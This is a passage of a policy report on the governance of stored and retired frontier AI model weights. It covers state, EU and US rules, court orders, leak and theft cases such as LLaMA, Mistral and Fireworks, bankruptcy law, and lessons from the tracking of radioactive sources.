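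Storing a model in New York does not by itself bring it under the New York law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that set out the current version, limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a company trained a model in Texas, retired it and left it on a drive in Buffalo, the law seems not to cover it.

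Unlike California's clause on weights, New York's law addresses transfers of ownership. Under the section reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model is transferred. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to list its models or copies of them. The office may write rules requiring further reports, so it could ask for such a list without new legislation.

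New York's AI oversight office is only just starting work. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

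### Three stored models under the European and Californian rules

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and stores three models whose weights it has never published. The first is a flagship it launched in 2024 and has since retired. The second is a helpful-only variant of its current flagship. The third is a checkpoint from December 2022.

| Stored model | EU Code, Commitment 6 | California, SB 53 |
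|---|---|---|
| Retired flagship from 2024 | Covered at retirement, but almost certainly exempt by now | Probably below the size threshold |
| Helpful-only variant of the current flagship | Covered, unless a downloadable model is better | Covered if training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Checkpoint from December 2022 | Exempt | Below the size threshold |

The retired flagship could be a model like Claude Opus 3 or GPT-4o. In Europe, it would still be protected after years on sale and retirement, but the best downloadable models have overtaken it. In California, it probably never qualified, because outside estimates generally put the flagships of 2024 below 10²⁶ operations, though developers rarely publish how much computation they used. The uncertainty about "unreleased" will matter more when companies retire the larger models they have trained since.

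California's threshold is a fixed number, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 will still be a frontier model under the act in 2040. In Europe, the same model will presumably have become exempt long before then because of downloadable models.

The rules best cover the helpful-only variant, which seems right, since it is the most useful to a thief. The Code's glossary expressly includes versions of the most advanced models that have few or no safeguards. Signatories must give their evaluators access to such a version where appropriate, and secure that access. In California, the variant is unreleased on either reading of the word, because customers never had it. But neither text requires the company to delete the variant or move it somewhere safer after testing. The European exemption compares models by capability, whether or not they refuse requests, so it will eventually apply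 to this variant too.

By December 2022, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 but had not yet released it. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. Many downloadable models are now far more capable than GPT-4 was.

California defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, this excludes early checkpoints of a model that is covered once finished. If the full run takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the definition excludes every checkpoint from the first third of the run. A regulator might well treat the checkpoints and the finished model as one model. The EU Code is clearer because its duties apply over the model's whole life, including its development.

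### Federal rules, Chinese rules and voluntary guidance

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required licences for sending the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to many countries. The rule would have limited where developers could keep these weights, and companies would have needed to know the location of every copy. The department abandoned it in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply. No US federal or Chinese rule from 2026 appears to directly address stored weights. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover stored models that are not in use.

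Voluntary guidance covers retirement more fully. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. In it, NIST recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) and having procedures to decommission them safely and without increasing risk (Govern 1.7). In the accompanying playbook, NIST suggests setting a policy on where and for how long to keep decommissioned models and related material, and preserving whatever people would need to run or understand the model later.

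NIST's Govern 1.7 addresses the storage of old models more directly than any of the statutes. It is very general, because NIST had to write for a bank replacing its credit-scoring software as well as for a company with a trillion-parameter model, and nobody checks whether anyone follows it. It could become binding in California, where large developers must describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. A company that adopted Govern 1.7 in its framework would have to carry it out.

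The best-known study of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Its urgent recommendations include gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and reducing the number of people with access. A company has to find its copies before it can gather them, so the first recommendation amounts to advice to take an inventory.

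The RAND study is now partly of historical interest because later documents have absorbed much of it. NIST's 2024 guidance on secure software development for generative AI includes protecting weights from unauthorised access. The EU Code, the more important successor, includes several of RAND's measures in its appendix, such as hardened interfaces and protections against insiders. Its signatories must also explain to the AI Office how far their security matches guidance such as RAND's. Nevo and colleagues were writing about theft, however, not about when to delete a copy.

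### Orders to keep and orders to destroy

A developer may also have to follow orders about particular files. In the United States, companies involved in a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations it would otherwise have deleted at users' request. OpenAI no longer had to save new conversations after that September.

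The order covered conversations rather than weights, but weights could easily be evidence in a case like this. The Times alleges that the models memorised its articles, and the most direct way to test that is to run the models. It also asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its work. A developer facing demands both to preserve and to destroy an old model might have to store it securely for years before deleting it.

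Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

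An order like that depends on the company's records. Everalbum had to work out which models it had trained on which photos. If an engineer had saved an experimental model under an uninformative name, the company could have missed it and sworn in good faith that the deletion was complete.

When the two kinds of order conflict, the preservation order usually takes priority. The commission's deletion orders commonly let a company keep material for as long as a court or another law requires it. Someone then has to remember that the file exists and is due for destruction. Anthropic's promise to keep its models already allows for a deletion order.

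Signatories of the EU Code must keep a model's technical documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, even if they delete the weights sooner. A company that keeps the weights for longer, as Anthropic intends to, could eventually hold models whose documentation it no longer has to keep.

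## Leaks, company sales and insolvencies: how weights leave their owner's control

Few companies have confirmed losing control of model weights. In most confirmed cases, the developer lost control of a copy it had given to someone else or kept on someone else's machines.

### Cases in which outsiders reached the weights

The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced four language models and offered the weights to researchers, reviewing applications one by one. On March 3, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download all four through BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader also passes pieces of the file to others. At 2 bytes per weight, the four models took up about 235 gigabytes.

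Meta presumably learned of the leak from the public posts. It sent removal requests to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and to GitHub, where a programmer had published a script for downloading the weights. The requests took down some links but did not affect copies already on people's computers. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risk. The question became much less urgent in July, when Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

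In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures. The company's image models and source code were soon circulating by BitTorrent, and hobbyists merged the stolen weights into models of their own. Even if someone could have deleted every exact copy, part of the stolen weights would have survived in those merged models.

The Mistral leak is more relevant to dormant weights because the model was old. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral AI sold only through an interface. On January 31 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. Mistral had made the model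 quickly by retraining Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers.

Mensch said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked, but didn't say whether the watermark identified the customer. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to recall it. Mensch commented on the uploader's page, suggesting they consider attribution, and the files stayed up. Users soon converted the weights back to 16 bits and began merging the model with others. The conversion doesn't restore the precision lost in compression, but it makes the model easier to modify.

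The most recent case is Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On October 24, an intruder reached its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On November 9, Fireworks disclosed that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

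"Incomplete" could mean that the weights were unfinished or that the intruders reached only some of a finished model's files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the weights as unfinished, which suggests checkpoints from training jobs still under way, and those would run. If the intruders reached only some of the files, the loss is much smaller, because a model with large pieces missing is generally useless. It is also unclear whether they copied the weights or only had access to them. Fireworks linked the attack to criminals who hijack companies' AI accounts and resell the access, so the weights may not have been their target.

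An owner can do little at that point. Notion, a workplace software company and Fireworks customer, learned of the incident on November 2, disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its data there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that intruders might have accessed its customers' data. The deletion prevented further exposure but could not retrieve anything already taken.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

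In April 2026 unauthorized users gained access to a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, apparently without obtaining its weights. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum started using it on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. One was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). The group guessed the model's location, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They were reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

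Anthropic first said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. It gave a fuller account in a risk report that August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip led the company to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and said nobody took weights or reached customer data. The timing and the contractors' role suggest this is the episode Bloomberg reported, although the published accounts don't explicitly connect the two.

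Anthropic learned of the access from an outsider, much as Meta presumably did with LLaMA, but Anthropic could end it the same day because anyone using an API key depends on the developer's machines to answer each request. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without those machines.

Access to a running model can still seriously harm its developer. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six Chinese AI companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the campaigns as industrial in scale. Full retirement ends this risk, because nobody can distil a model that no longer runs, but it leaves the weights as exposed to theft as before.

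### Which failures a registry would have caught

A registry would not have stopped the LLaMA leak. Meta already had the beginnings of one because it had approved every recipient, but an approved recipient can still pass on a file. At best, a list of recipients narrows the search for the leaker. NovelAI's staff presumably knew where their current models were, and a thief still took them. In the Mythos case, the weak point was a key to a running service, which a registry of stored copies wouldn't normally include.

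The Mistral leak is the most plausible exception. A registry that covered customers' copies, and gave each a date for return or deletion, would have flagged an old prototype still on a customer's computer. Someone at Mistral would then have had to ask the customer to delete it and confirm the deletion. The customer's employee might still have kept a private copy, but fewer people would have had access, and for less time.

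After the break-in at Fireworks, a customer with a registry that accurately listed its files on Fireworks' machines could have started assessing the damage on the day of the first notice, instead of waiting up to a month for a detailed answer. Investigators would still have needed access logs to find out what the intruders had opened.

Some security measures also help an owner keep track of copies, as a registry would. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and restrictions on where in the cloud weights can be stored. The storage restrictions make it harder for a copy to end up somewhere nobody thinks to look. According to a security blogger's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten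 controls without identifying which six.

None of these cases began with weights that their owner had forgotten, so the argument for a registry of dormant weights rests mostly on reasoning about how organisations lose track of things and on experience in other fields, rather than on known leaks.

### When the staff leave or the company closes

A company can keep its weights but lose most of the people who understand them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees. It also paid a reported $650 million, largely for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection survived under a new chief executive and kept its chatbot, Pi, running. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company, and cleared it.

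Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, which built models to operate software, and Google made one that August with the chatbot company Character.AI. In each case the larger firm hired leading staff and licensed the technology, and the smaller one kept operating. Character.AI has since moved towards open-weight models from other developers. Its founders have left, and its own earlier models may now be dormant in its possession.

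The parties to these deals have said almost nothing about the weight files. A non-exclusive licence presumably gave the larger firm a copy of at least some weights, so two companies would now hold them instead of one. It isn't public which versions were transferred, whether intermediate checkpoints were included, or who must delete what if a licence ends. Inflection and Adept now have to manage weights largely without the people who made them, much as the Juárez hospital was left with its radiotherapy machine.

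The evidence is better for Coqui, a small speech software company that announced its closure in January 2024. Its best-known model, XTTS, can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. The weights, a file of about 2 gigabytes, stayed on Hugging Face, where people continued to download them. Their licence forbids commercial use, and after the closure businesses could no longer buy a separate commercial licence from Coqui. Volunteers took over the surrounding software, but that doesn't make them responsible for the model.

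Coqui's XTTS is close to a publicly documented case of abandoned weights. Hugging Face still hosts the file and could remove it, so someone has some control over one copy. But the model is tiny compared with a frontier system, and because its weights were already public, Coqui could not have recalled them even while the company was in business.

### What happens in a bankruptcy

Under US law a company that can't pay its debts may reorganise under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code or close under Chapter 7. In Chapter 7 a trustee takes control of the company's property, sells what has value and divides the proceeds among creditors. A good model's weights might be the most valuable thing an AI company owns, so the trustee would have a duty to look for a buyer.

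The Bankruptcy Code gives a trustee little guidance on who should buy a failed company's model weights. It has special rules for selling customers' personal information, and when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, an ombudsman examined how a sale would affect customers' privacy. Nothing similar exists for model weights. The federal government can review some sales to foreign buyers on national security grounds, but a domestic buyer with poor security might face no objection. A promise like Anthropic's to keep weights for the company's lifetime probably wouldn't bind a trustee.

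Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome to the estate or of little value to it, after notifying creditors. Abandoned property normally goes back to the bankrupt company, which by then may have no staff, office or bank account. If the company listed an asset in its filings and the trustee never dealt with it, the asset returns to the company automatically when the case closes. An asset that the company failed to list remains the property of the estate, even after the trustee has stopped work.

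That last rule could easily apply to old checkpoints. The company's lawyers can list only what they know about, and they would probably start with the product on sale. Without a registry, a forgotten helpful-only variant could legally belong to an estate that nobody is administering. Under English law, whatever a dissolved company still owns generally passes to the Crown, so an official could become responsible for a model without knowing that it exists.

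The physical copies may have a different fate from the legal rights. If the company rented cloud storage and stopped paying, the provider would probably delete the files eventually under its standard terms, which might be the safest outcome. If the company owned its servers, the trustee could auction them, and lenders could reclaim any machines used as loan security. Before that, someone would have to erase any checkpoints left on the drives. Licensees can often keep using their copies even after a trustee cancels the licence agreement.

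### The *Midlantic* decision

The main limit on abandonment comes from *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, a 5–4 US Supreme Court decision from 1986. Quanta Resources processed waste oil at sites in New Jersey and New York City. When it went bankrupt in 1981, it left hundreds of thousands of gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals. Some of the oil was in leaking containers.

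The trustee could not sell the New York site, which was worth less than the debts secured on it. The trustee abandoned it over the objections of the city and state, dismissed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The public authorities then spent about $2.5 million cleaning up most of the site.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law or regulation "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". He reasoned that courts had limited abandonment in this way before Congress wrote section 554, and that Congress had not indicated that it wanted to change that. Justice William Rehnquist objected that section 554 contains no such exception. He also thought the ruling would in effect put the state's clean-up costs ahead of other creditors' claims.

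In a footnote, Powell limited the exception to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm" and excluded speculative future violations. Many lower courts have followed that footnote closely and let trustees abandon polluted land when the danger was not immediate, particularly if the estate had no money for a clean-up.

*Midlantic* probably wouldn't stop a bankruptcy trustee from abandoning model weights in most cases today. A state would first need a law that the abandonment would violate. California's SB 53 is the most likely candidate if the developer's published framework promised to protect unreleased weights, but a failing company could drop below the act's revenue threshold before its bankruptcy case ended. The state would also have to show an identified and imminent hazard, which is much harder with an encrypted file than with leaking drums of oil.

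A state would have a better argument if unencrypted drives due for auction held a helpful-only model that the developer's own tests had shown could help someone make a biological weapon. The hazard would be documented and the auction date known. A judge might well stop the trustee from abandoning those drives, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

Even then, *Midlantic* would solve only part of the problem, because it restricts abandonment but not sales. Stopping a trustee from selling the same model would require some other legal ground. But compliance should cost much less than it did at Quanta's sites. Cleaning up contaminated oil takes money that a bankrupt company doesn't have, and regulators often require holders of radioactive sources to set funds aside for the same reason. Erasing weights costs very little if the trustee knows where every copy is, so most of the expense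 would come from finding the copies after the engineers have left.

### The absence of reported harm

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of harm from abandoned frontier weights. This is some evidence that such harm has not been both frequent and conspicuous. It is little evidence of how likely harm is when weights are abandoned, because there have been so few cases of abandonment. No developer of frontier models, for example, appears to have gone through bankruptcy.

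Suppose, generously, that ten companies have so far left powerful weights without a responsible holder, and that none of those weights caused harm. If each case independently had a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing none in ten cases would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. By the usual statistical standard, ten harmless cases would therefore be compatible with a one-in-four risk of harm in each case. If outsiders would notice only half of all harmful cases, the 26% limit rises to about 52%.

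Outsiders would probably miss some thefts. A thief who copies a forgotten checkpoint leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing, and a thief who uses the model privately has no reason to reveal where it came from. California requires a report of stolen weights only after serious harm. Developers are also least protected against the people best able to steal quietly. Anthropic's August report puts sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers outside the scope of the company's current protections, as ai.rud.is notes, and states that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

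It would also be wrong to take a lack of reported thefts as a sign of hidden ones. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China had already done so. He may be right, but he offered no evidence, and he was talking about access to a running model, not possession of its weights.

The leaked models provide somewhat better evidence. Thousands of people have had LLaMA's weights since 2023, and no publicly known catastrophe has followed. This is reassuring about models as capable as LLaMA, but today's best systems are far more capable.

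## How radioactive sources are meant to be tracked until disposal

A company can keep an old AI model for decades without a licence, but in most countries anyone who keeps a strong radioactive source needs one. The owner must be licensed before acquiring the source, account for it until the end of its life, and pass it only to someone else who is licensed to hold it. Accident reports and undercover tests of the US system show that practice often falls short, but regulators have at least worked out a fairly complete set of rules.

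### The international code

The main international text is the IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2004), which is not legally binding. In 1999, statements by members of the agency's board suggested that a code of conduct would be the most widely acceptable form of international agreement, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003). The agency published a first version in 2001 and strengthened its security provisions after the September 11 attacks. According to the IAEA's *Management of Disused Radioactive Sources*, 153 countries have made a political commitment to the Code. The Code does not apply to military sources or to most nuclear material, such as reactor fuel.

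The Code gives prime responsibility for a source to the person or organisation licensed to have it, so the licence holder is its custodian in the sense used here for weights. A regulator, independent of anyone who uses or promotes sources, decides who may have one. It can require a safety assessment and a security plan from each applicant and attach conditions to the licence, including what will happen to the source after use. Licence holders must check their inventories regularly and promptly report any loss of control. The regulator inspects licence holders, sometimes without warning.

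Each country should also keep a national register of at least its most dangerous sources, and protect it because a thief could use it to find them. The IAEA's *National Strategy for Regaining Control over Orphan Sources*, a 2011 guide, lists the minimum contents of an entry, including the holder, the authorised use, the location, the serial numbers of the source and its machine, and the material and its activity on a stated date. The entry also records where the source came from, where it went if the holder passed it on, and the plan for its return or disposal. Of these details, location is the only one that the EU's code of practice for AI clearly requires in a developer's registry of weights.

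The rules on transfer are stricter for the strongest sources. Before one crosses a border, the exporting country should notify the importing country. Both governments should make sure that the recipient has a licence and that the importing country can regulate the source properly. If those conditions can't be met, the export may still go ahead in exceptional circumstances, provided the importing country consents and there is another arrangement for keeping the source safe. Suppliers also have to give the recipient the technical information needed to manage the source. A similar rule for AI models would have helped the staff who remained at Inflection and Adept.

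### How regulators rank sources by danger

Regulators cannot watch every thickness gauge as closely as a cancer-treatment machine, so the IAEA ranks sources by the ratio A/D. A is the source's activity, the number of its atoms that decay each second, usually given in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions per second. D is the activity at which a source of that material becomes dangerous, meaning that if not kept under control it could cause severe injuries such as burns or radiation sickness, rather than only a slightly higher chance of cancer years later. D is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 40 TBq for promethium-147, whose radiation penetrates much less.

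The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* divides the ratio into five bands:

| Category | A/D | Danger from an unshielded source | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal to someone close by for a few minutes to an hour | Radiotherapy machines, industrial irradiators |
| 2 | 10 to below 1,000 | Possibly fatal within hours to days | Inspecting welds |
| 3 | 1 to below 10 | Possibly, but not probably, fatal within days to weeks | High-activity industrial gauges, measurements in oil wells |
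| 4 | 0.01 to below 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | Thickness gauges, bone-density scanners |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above the level exempt from regulation | No permanent injury expected | Small laboratory instruments |

Take a caesium-137 source of 50.9 TBq, the strength of the one that scrap collectors broke open in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. D for caesium-137 is 0.1 TBq, so

A/D = 50.9 ÷ 0.1 = 509,

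which is in Category 2. The IAEA's orphan-source guide nevertheless lists the Goiânia source as Category 1, presumably because it came from a radiotherapy machine and such machines are in Category 1 by default. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the strictest rules generally apply to both categories.

A source moves down the categories as it decays. Caesium-137 loses half its activity about every 30 years, so the ratio in this example would stay above 10 for about 170 years and above 1 for about 270. A 4 TBq source of iridium-192, which engineers use to inspect welds, starts at a ratio of 50, but its half-life is 74 days, so the ratio drops below 1 in about 14 months. Anyone who knows the material, the activity and the date of measurement can work out the category for any later date without opening the container.

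Regulators can also add up the ratios of sources kept together. A gauge with a ratio of 0.6 is in Category 4, but twenty of them in one room have a total ratio of 12, which puts the room in Category 2.

The ratio measures little besides injury to people. If someone used explosives to scatter caesium over a city centre, the radiation might kill nobody but still leave the district unusable for months. The Code's drafters acknowledged that the ranking does not fully cover such effects, and the disagreement over which sources to track is largely about how much weight to give those effects.

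### Sources that nobody uses any more

*Development of Approach for Long-Term Management of Disused Sealed Radioactive Sources* (Kinker, Reber and colleagues, 2013) describes the end of a source's useful life as a turning point in how well it is controlled. While a hospital is using a machine to treat patients, staff would notice within a day if it disappeared. Once the hospital stops using it, the source inside costs money and brings no benefit, and nobody has a reason to look at it.

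The IAEA held three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 on guidance for managing disused sources. The last ended without consensus on the text, and the IAEA's board approved a revised version in September 2017. The IAEA published it in 2018 as the *Guidance on the Management of Disused Radioactive Sources*, which supplements the Code and is also non-binding. Only 75 countries have committed to it, about half as many as to the Code.

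Under the guidance, planning for disposal should begin before a source is bought. An applicant for a licence should already have arrangements and money in place for the source's retirement. The holder should tell the regulator when the source is no longer in use. The holder may then keep it on its own premises, but the regulator should set a time limit. A source with a half-life under about 100 days can stay in a secure store until it has decayed enough to throw away. Keeping a longer-lived source in a user's storeroom for years increases the risk and complicates the steps that follow.

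The guidance lists several options for a source after short-term storage and expressly does not rank them. Another user may take the source for a different purpose, such as calibrating radiation detectors. A specialist may recycle the material into a new source, which is much harder than handing over a machine. The holder may return the source to a supplier, who decides whether to reuse it or treat it as waste. The source can also go to a dedicated long-term store and eventually to disposal, which the Code defines as placing it in a suitable facility with no intention of retrieving it. Long-term storage is a stage before disposal because it depends on a regulator and a budget, and nobody can guarantee either indefinitely.

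Returning a source to its supplier often fails, although it sounds like the simplest option. By the time a source is 30 years old, the supplier may be bankrupt or unidentifiable, the approved transport container may no longer exist, and the supplier's country may have banned imports of radioactive waste. The IAEA therefore recommends a written agreement before purchase that covers the return deadline, transport and division of costs. In a survey the IAEA presented to member states, many countries still had trouble deciding when a disused source becomes waste and setting up a national disposal programme.

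### The US National Source Tracking System

The United States has one of the more detailed tracking rules. Its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), created the National Source Tracking System, a central database of sources in Categories 1 and 2. In the rule that set up the system, the NRC (2006) required manufacturers to give each of these sources a unique serial number, and licence holders to report the ones they already had. The original deadlines were in November 2007, but the NRC later gave licence holders until January 31, 2009.

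Licence holders must report the manufacture, transfer, receipt, disassembly or disposal of a nationally tracked source. Reports are due by the close of the next business day, under the version of the rule in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*).

If a manufacturer ships a source to a hospital on a Friday, it must report the shipment by the end of Monday. The report gives the source's serial number, material and activity, the hospital's name and licence number, the shipping date and the expected arrival date. If the source arrives on Wednesday, the hospital has until the end of Thursday to file its own report, which names the sender. The two organisations therefore report the same shipment independently. If the expected arrival date passes and the hospital has reported nothing, the regulator has a reason to ask whether someone forgot the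 paperwork or the source is missing.

Every January, each licence holder must reconcile the sources it has with its entries in the database. It must resolve any discrepancy by filing the missing or corrected reports, and confirm by January 31 that the data are correct. If it discovers an error at another time of year, it must correct it within five business days. Because licence holders do the reconciling themselves, a careless one could confirm its entries without looking at its sources, although other regulations require physical inventories.

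The five transactions do not include ceasing to use a source. A hospital could leave a source in a locked room for 20 years, correctly confirm its presence every January, and comply with the tracking rule throughout. The system would have worked, because the source would still have a known holder, but it would not have brought disposal any closer. A registry of model weights could fail in the same way, by accurately listing thousands of checkpoints without prompting anyone to decide whether to keep them.

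Category 3 sources are outside the system. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, is concerned that someone could make a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. It wants Congress to direct the NRC to include Category 3 sources immediately and to make sellers check with the regulator that a buyer's licence is genuine. GAO still listed the matter as open in 2026. A House bill would require the NRC to consider social and economic damage in its decisions, but it was still in committee in February 2026.

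The NRC is also rewriting its regulations as a whole. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed changes to the security rules for the two strongest categories of source. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed November 26 as the planned date for the final version. These rules cover guarding sources, not reporting where they are.

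### The EU's rules and the money for disposal

The EU's rules are in Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom, a general law on radiation protection that member states had to implement by February 2018. They apply to every "high-activity sealed source", a class whose thresholds come from the IAEA's D values, so they cover Category 3 as well as Categories 1 and 2. A 0.5 TBq caesium gauge, at five times the D value, is a high-activity source in France but does not appear in the US tracking system.

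The deadlines are looser than the American ones. Holders send their records to the national authority soon after they acquire a source, again when the situation changes, and otherwise at intervals that each country chooses. They must also check regularly that each source is still where it should be and appears to be in good condition. Unlike the US tracking rule, these rules require holders who stop using a source to return it to the supplier, or transfer it to a recognised facility or another licensed holder, "without undue delay", unless the authority agrees to something else.

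Before a country licenses a high-activity source, the directive requires the applicant to make adequate provision for managing it after use, through financial security or an equivalent. That provision must still work if the holder becomes insolvent or closes. Each country must also arrange funding to recover orphan sources. The directive doesn't set an amount, so the protection probably varies a good deal from country to country.

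Financial security can take the form of a trust fund, an insurance policy, a bank guarantee or a surety bond, in which a third party promises to pay if the holder can't. It protects the public from having to pay for a bankrupt company's sources. It also gives a solvent company less reason to delay disposal. Without it, a manager can put off a large disposal bill for another year by leaving the source in the storeroom, whereas delay saves much less if the money is already set aside. The United States has required financial security from fewer holders, though the NRC has approved work on a rule to extend the requirement to certain Category 1 and 2 sources.

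### How to look for sources outside the system

Licensing and financial security don't help with sources that people lost or abandoned before the rules existed. For those, the IAEA's orphan-source guide describes a national search that begins with desk work. A small team decides what to look for, usually sources in Categories 1 to 3, though a country with few trained staff might start with one region or with the scrap-metal trade. The team then compares the national register with the sources that ought to exist. Breweries and soft-drink bottlers, for instance, often use radioactive gauges to check that cans are full. If a country has a dozen bottling plants and the register lists none of them, someone should call the plants to ask whether they have gauges.

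The team pays special attention to disused sources, which the agency considers the largest group of potential orphan sources. Holders often fail to declare a source disused even after several idle years, so investigators ask them how often they use each source and look at how they store it.

Next, the team searches records that other people kept for their own reasons. Manufacturers know what they shipped and where. Customs offices, transport companies and old inspection files may also have records. Those from waste stores are particularly helpful. For example, a university that sent radioactive waste to the national store in 1985 but is not on today's register may still have more. All these records are valuable because they don't depend on the current holder's memory or honesty. An AI developer has comparable evidence in its cloud bills and the job logs of its training clusters.

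Interviews fill some of the gaps. The agency recommends finding the people who first worked with radioactive material in the country and talking to them before they die. Some workers will need anonymity or immunity from prosecution before they admit where they dumped something. A company that uses sources can also name its competitors, and the team visits any that have no licence.

The team usually goes out with radiation detectors only after this, but if a dangerous source is known to be missing, it should start an emergency search at once. Fixed detectors work best where traffic is concentrated, such as at ports and scrapyard gates. Searching the countryside is expensive and rarely succeeds. In one survey in Georgia, a helicopter with a French detection system flew for 81 hours over 1,200 square kilometres of the more populated areas. It found one caesium source of around 0.0001 TBq, with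 a ratio of 0.001, which puts it in Category 5. Two far stronger strontium sources were discovered late in 2001 because they had seriously injured three woodcutters. A much cheaper method is for inspectors to carry a detector through a building's basement during a routine visit.

When someone finds an orphan source, the authorities make it safe, bring it under regulatory control, and then reuse it or manage it as a disused source. Under the IAEA's 2018 guidance, a finder who promptly reports it should face no penalty or liability. Otherwise, a scrap dealer whose radiation alarm goes off would have a good reason to send the load elsewhere instead of reporting it.

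At every stage, the team deals first with any source likely to kill or injure someone, then with what the IAEA calls "accidents waiting to happen", such as a radiotherapy machine in an unlocked building. After that, it considers cost and speed. Some improvements cost nothing, such as inspecting sources in order of category instead of province by province. The team then reviews the plan every year.

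The agency suggests higher licence fees to push holders into giving up disused sources, but warns that high fees may discourage people from registering such sources at all. Both effects are plausible, since a fee puts pressure on holders the regulator already knows about and gives everyone else a reason not to register. Higher fees would therefore probably work better after an amnesty than before one.

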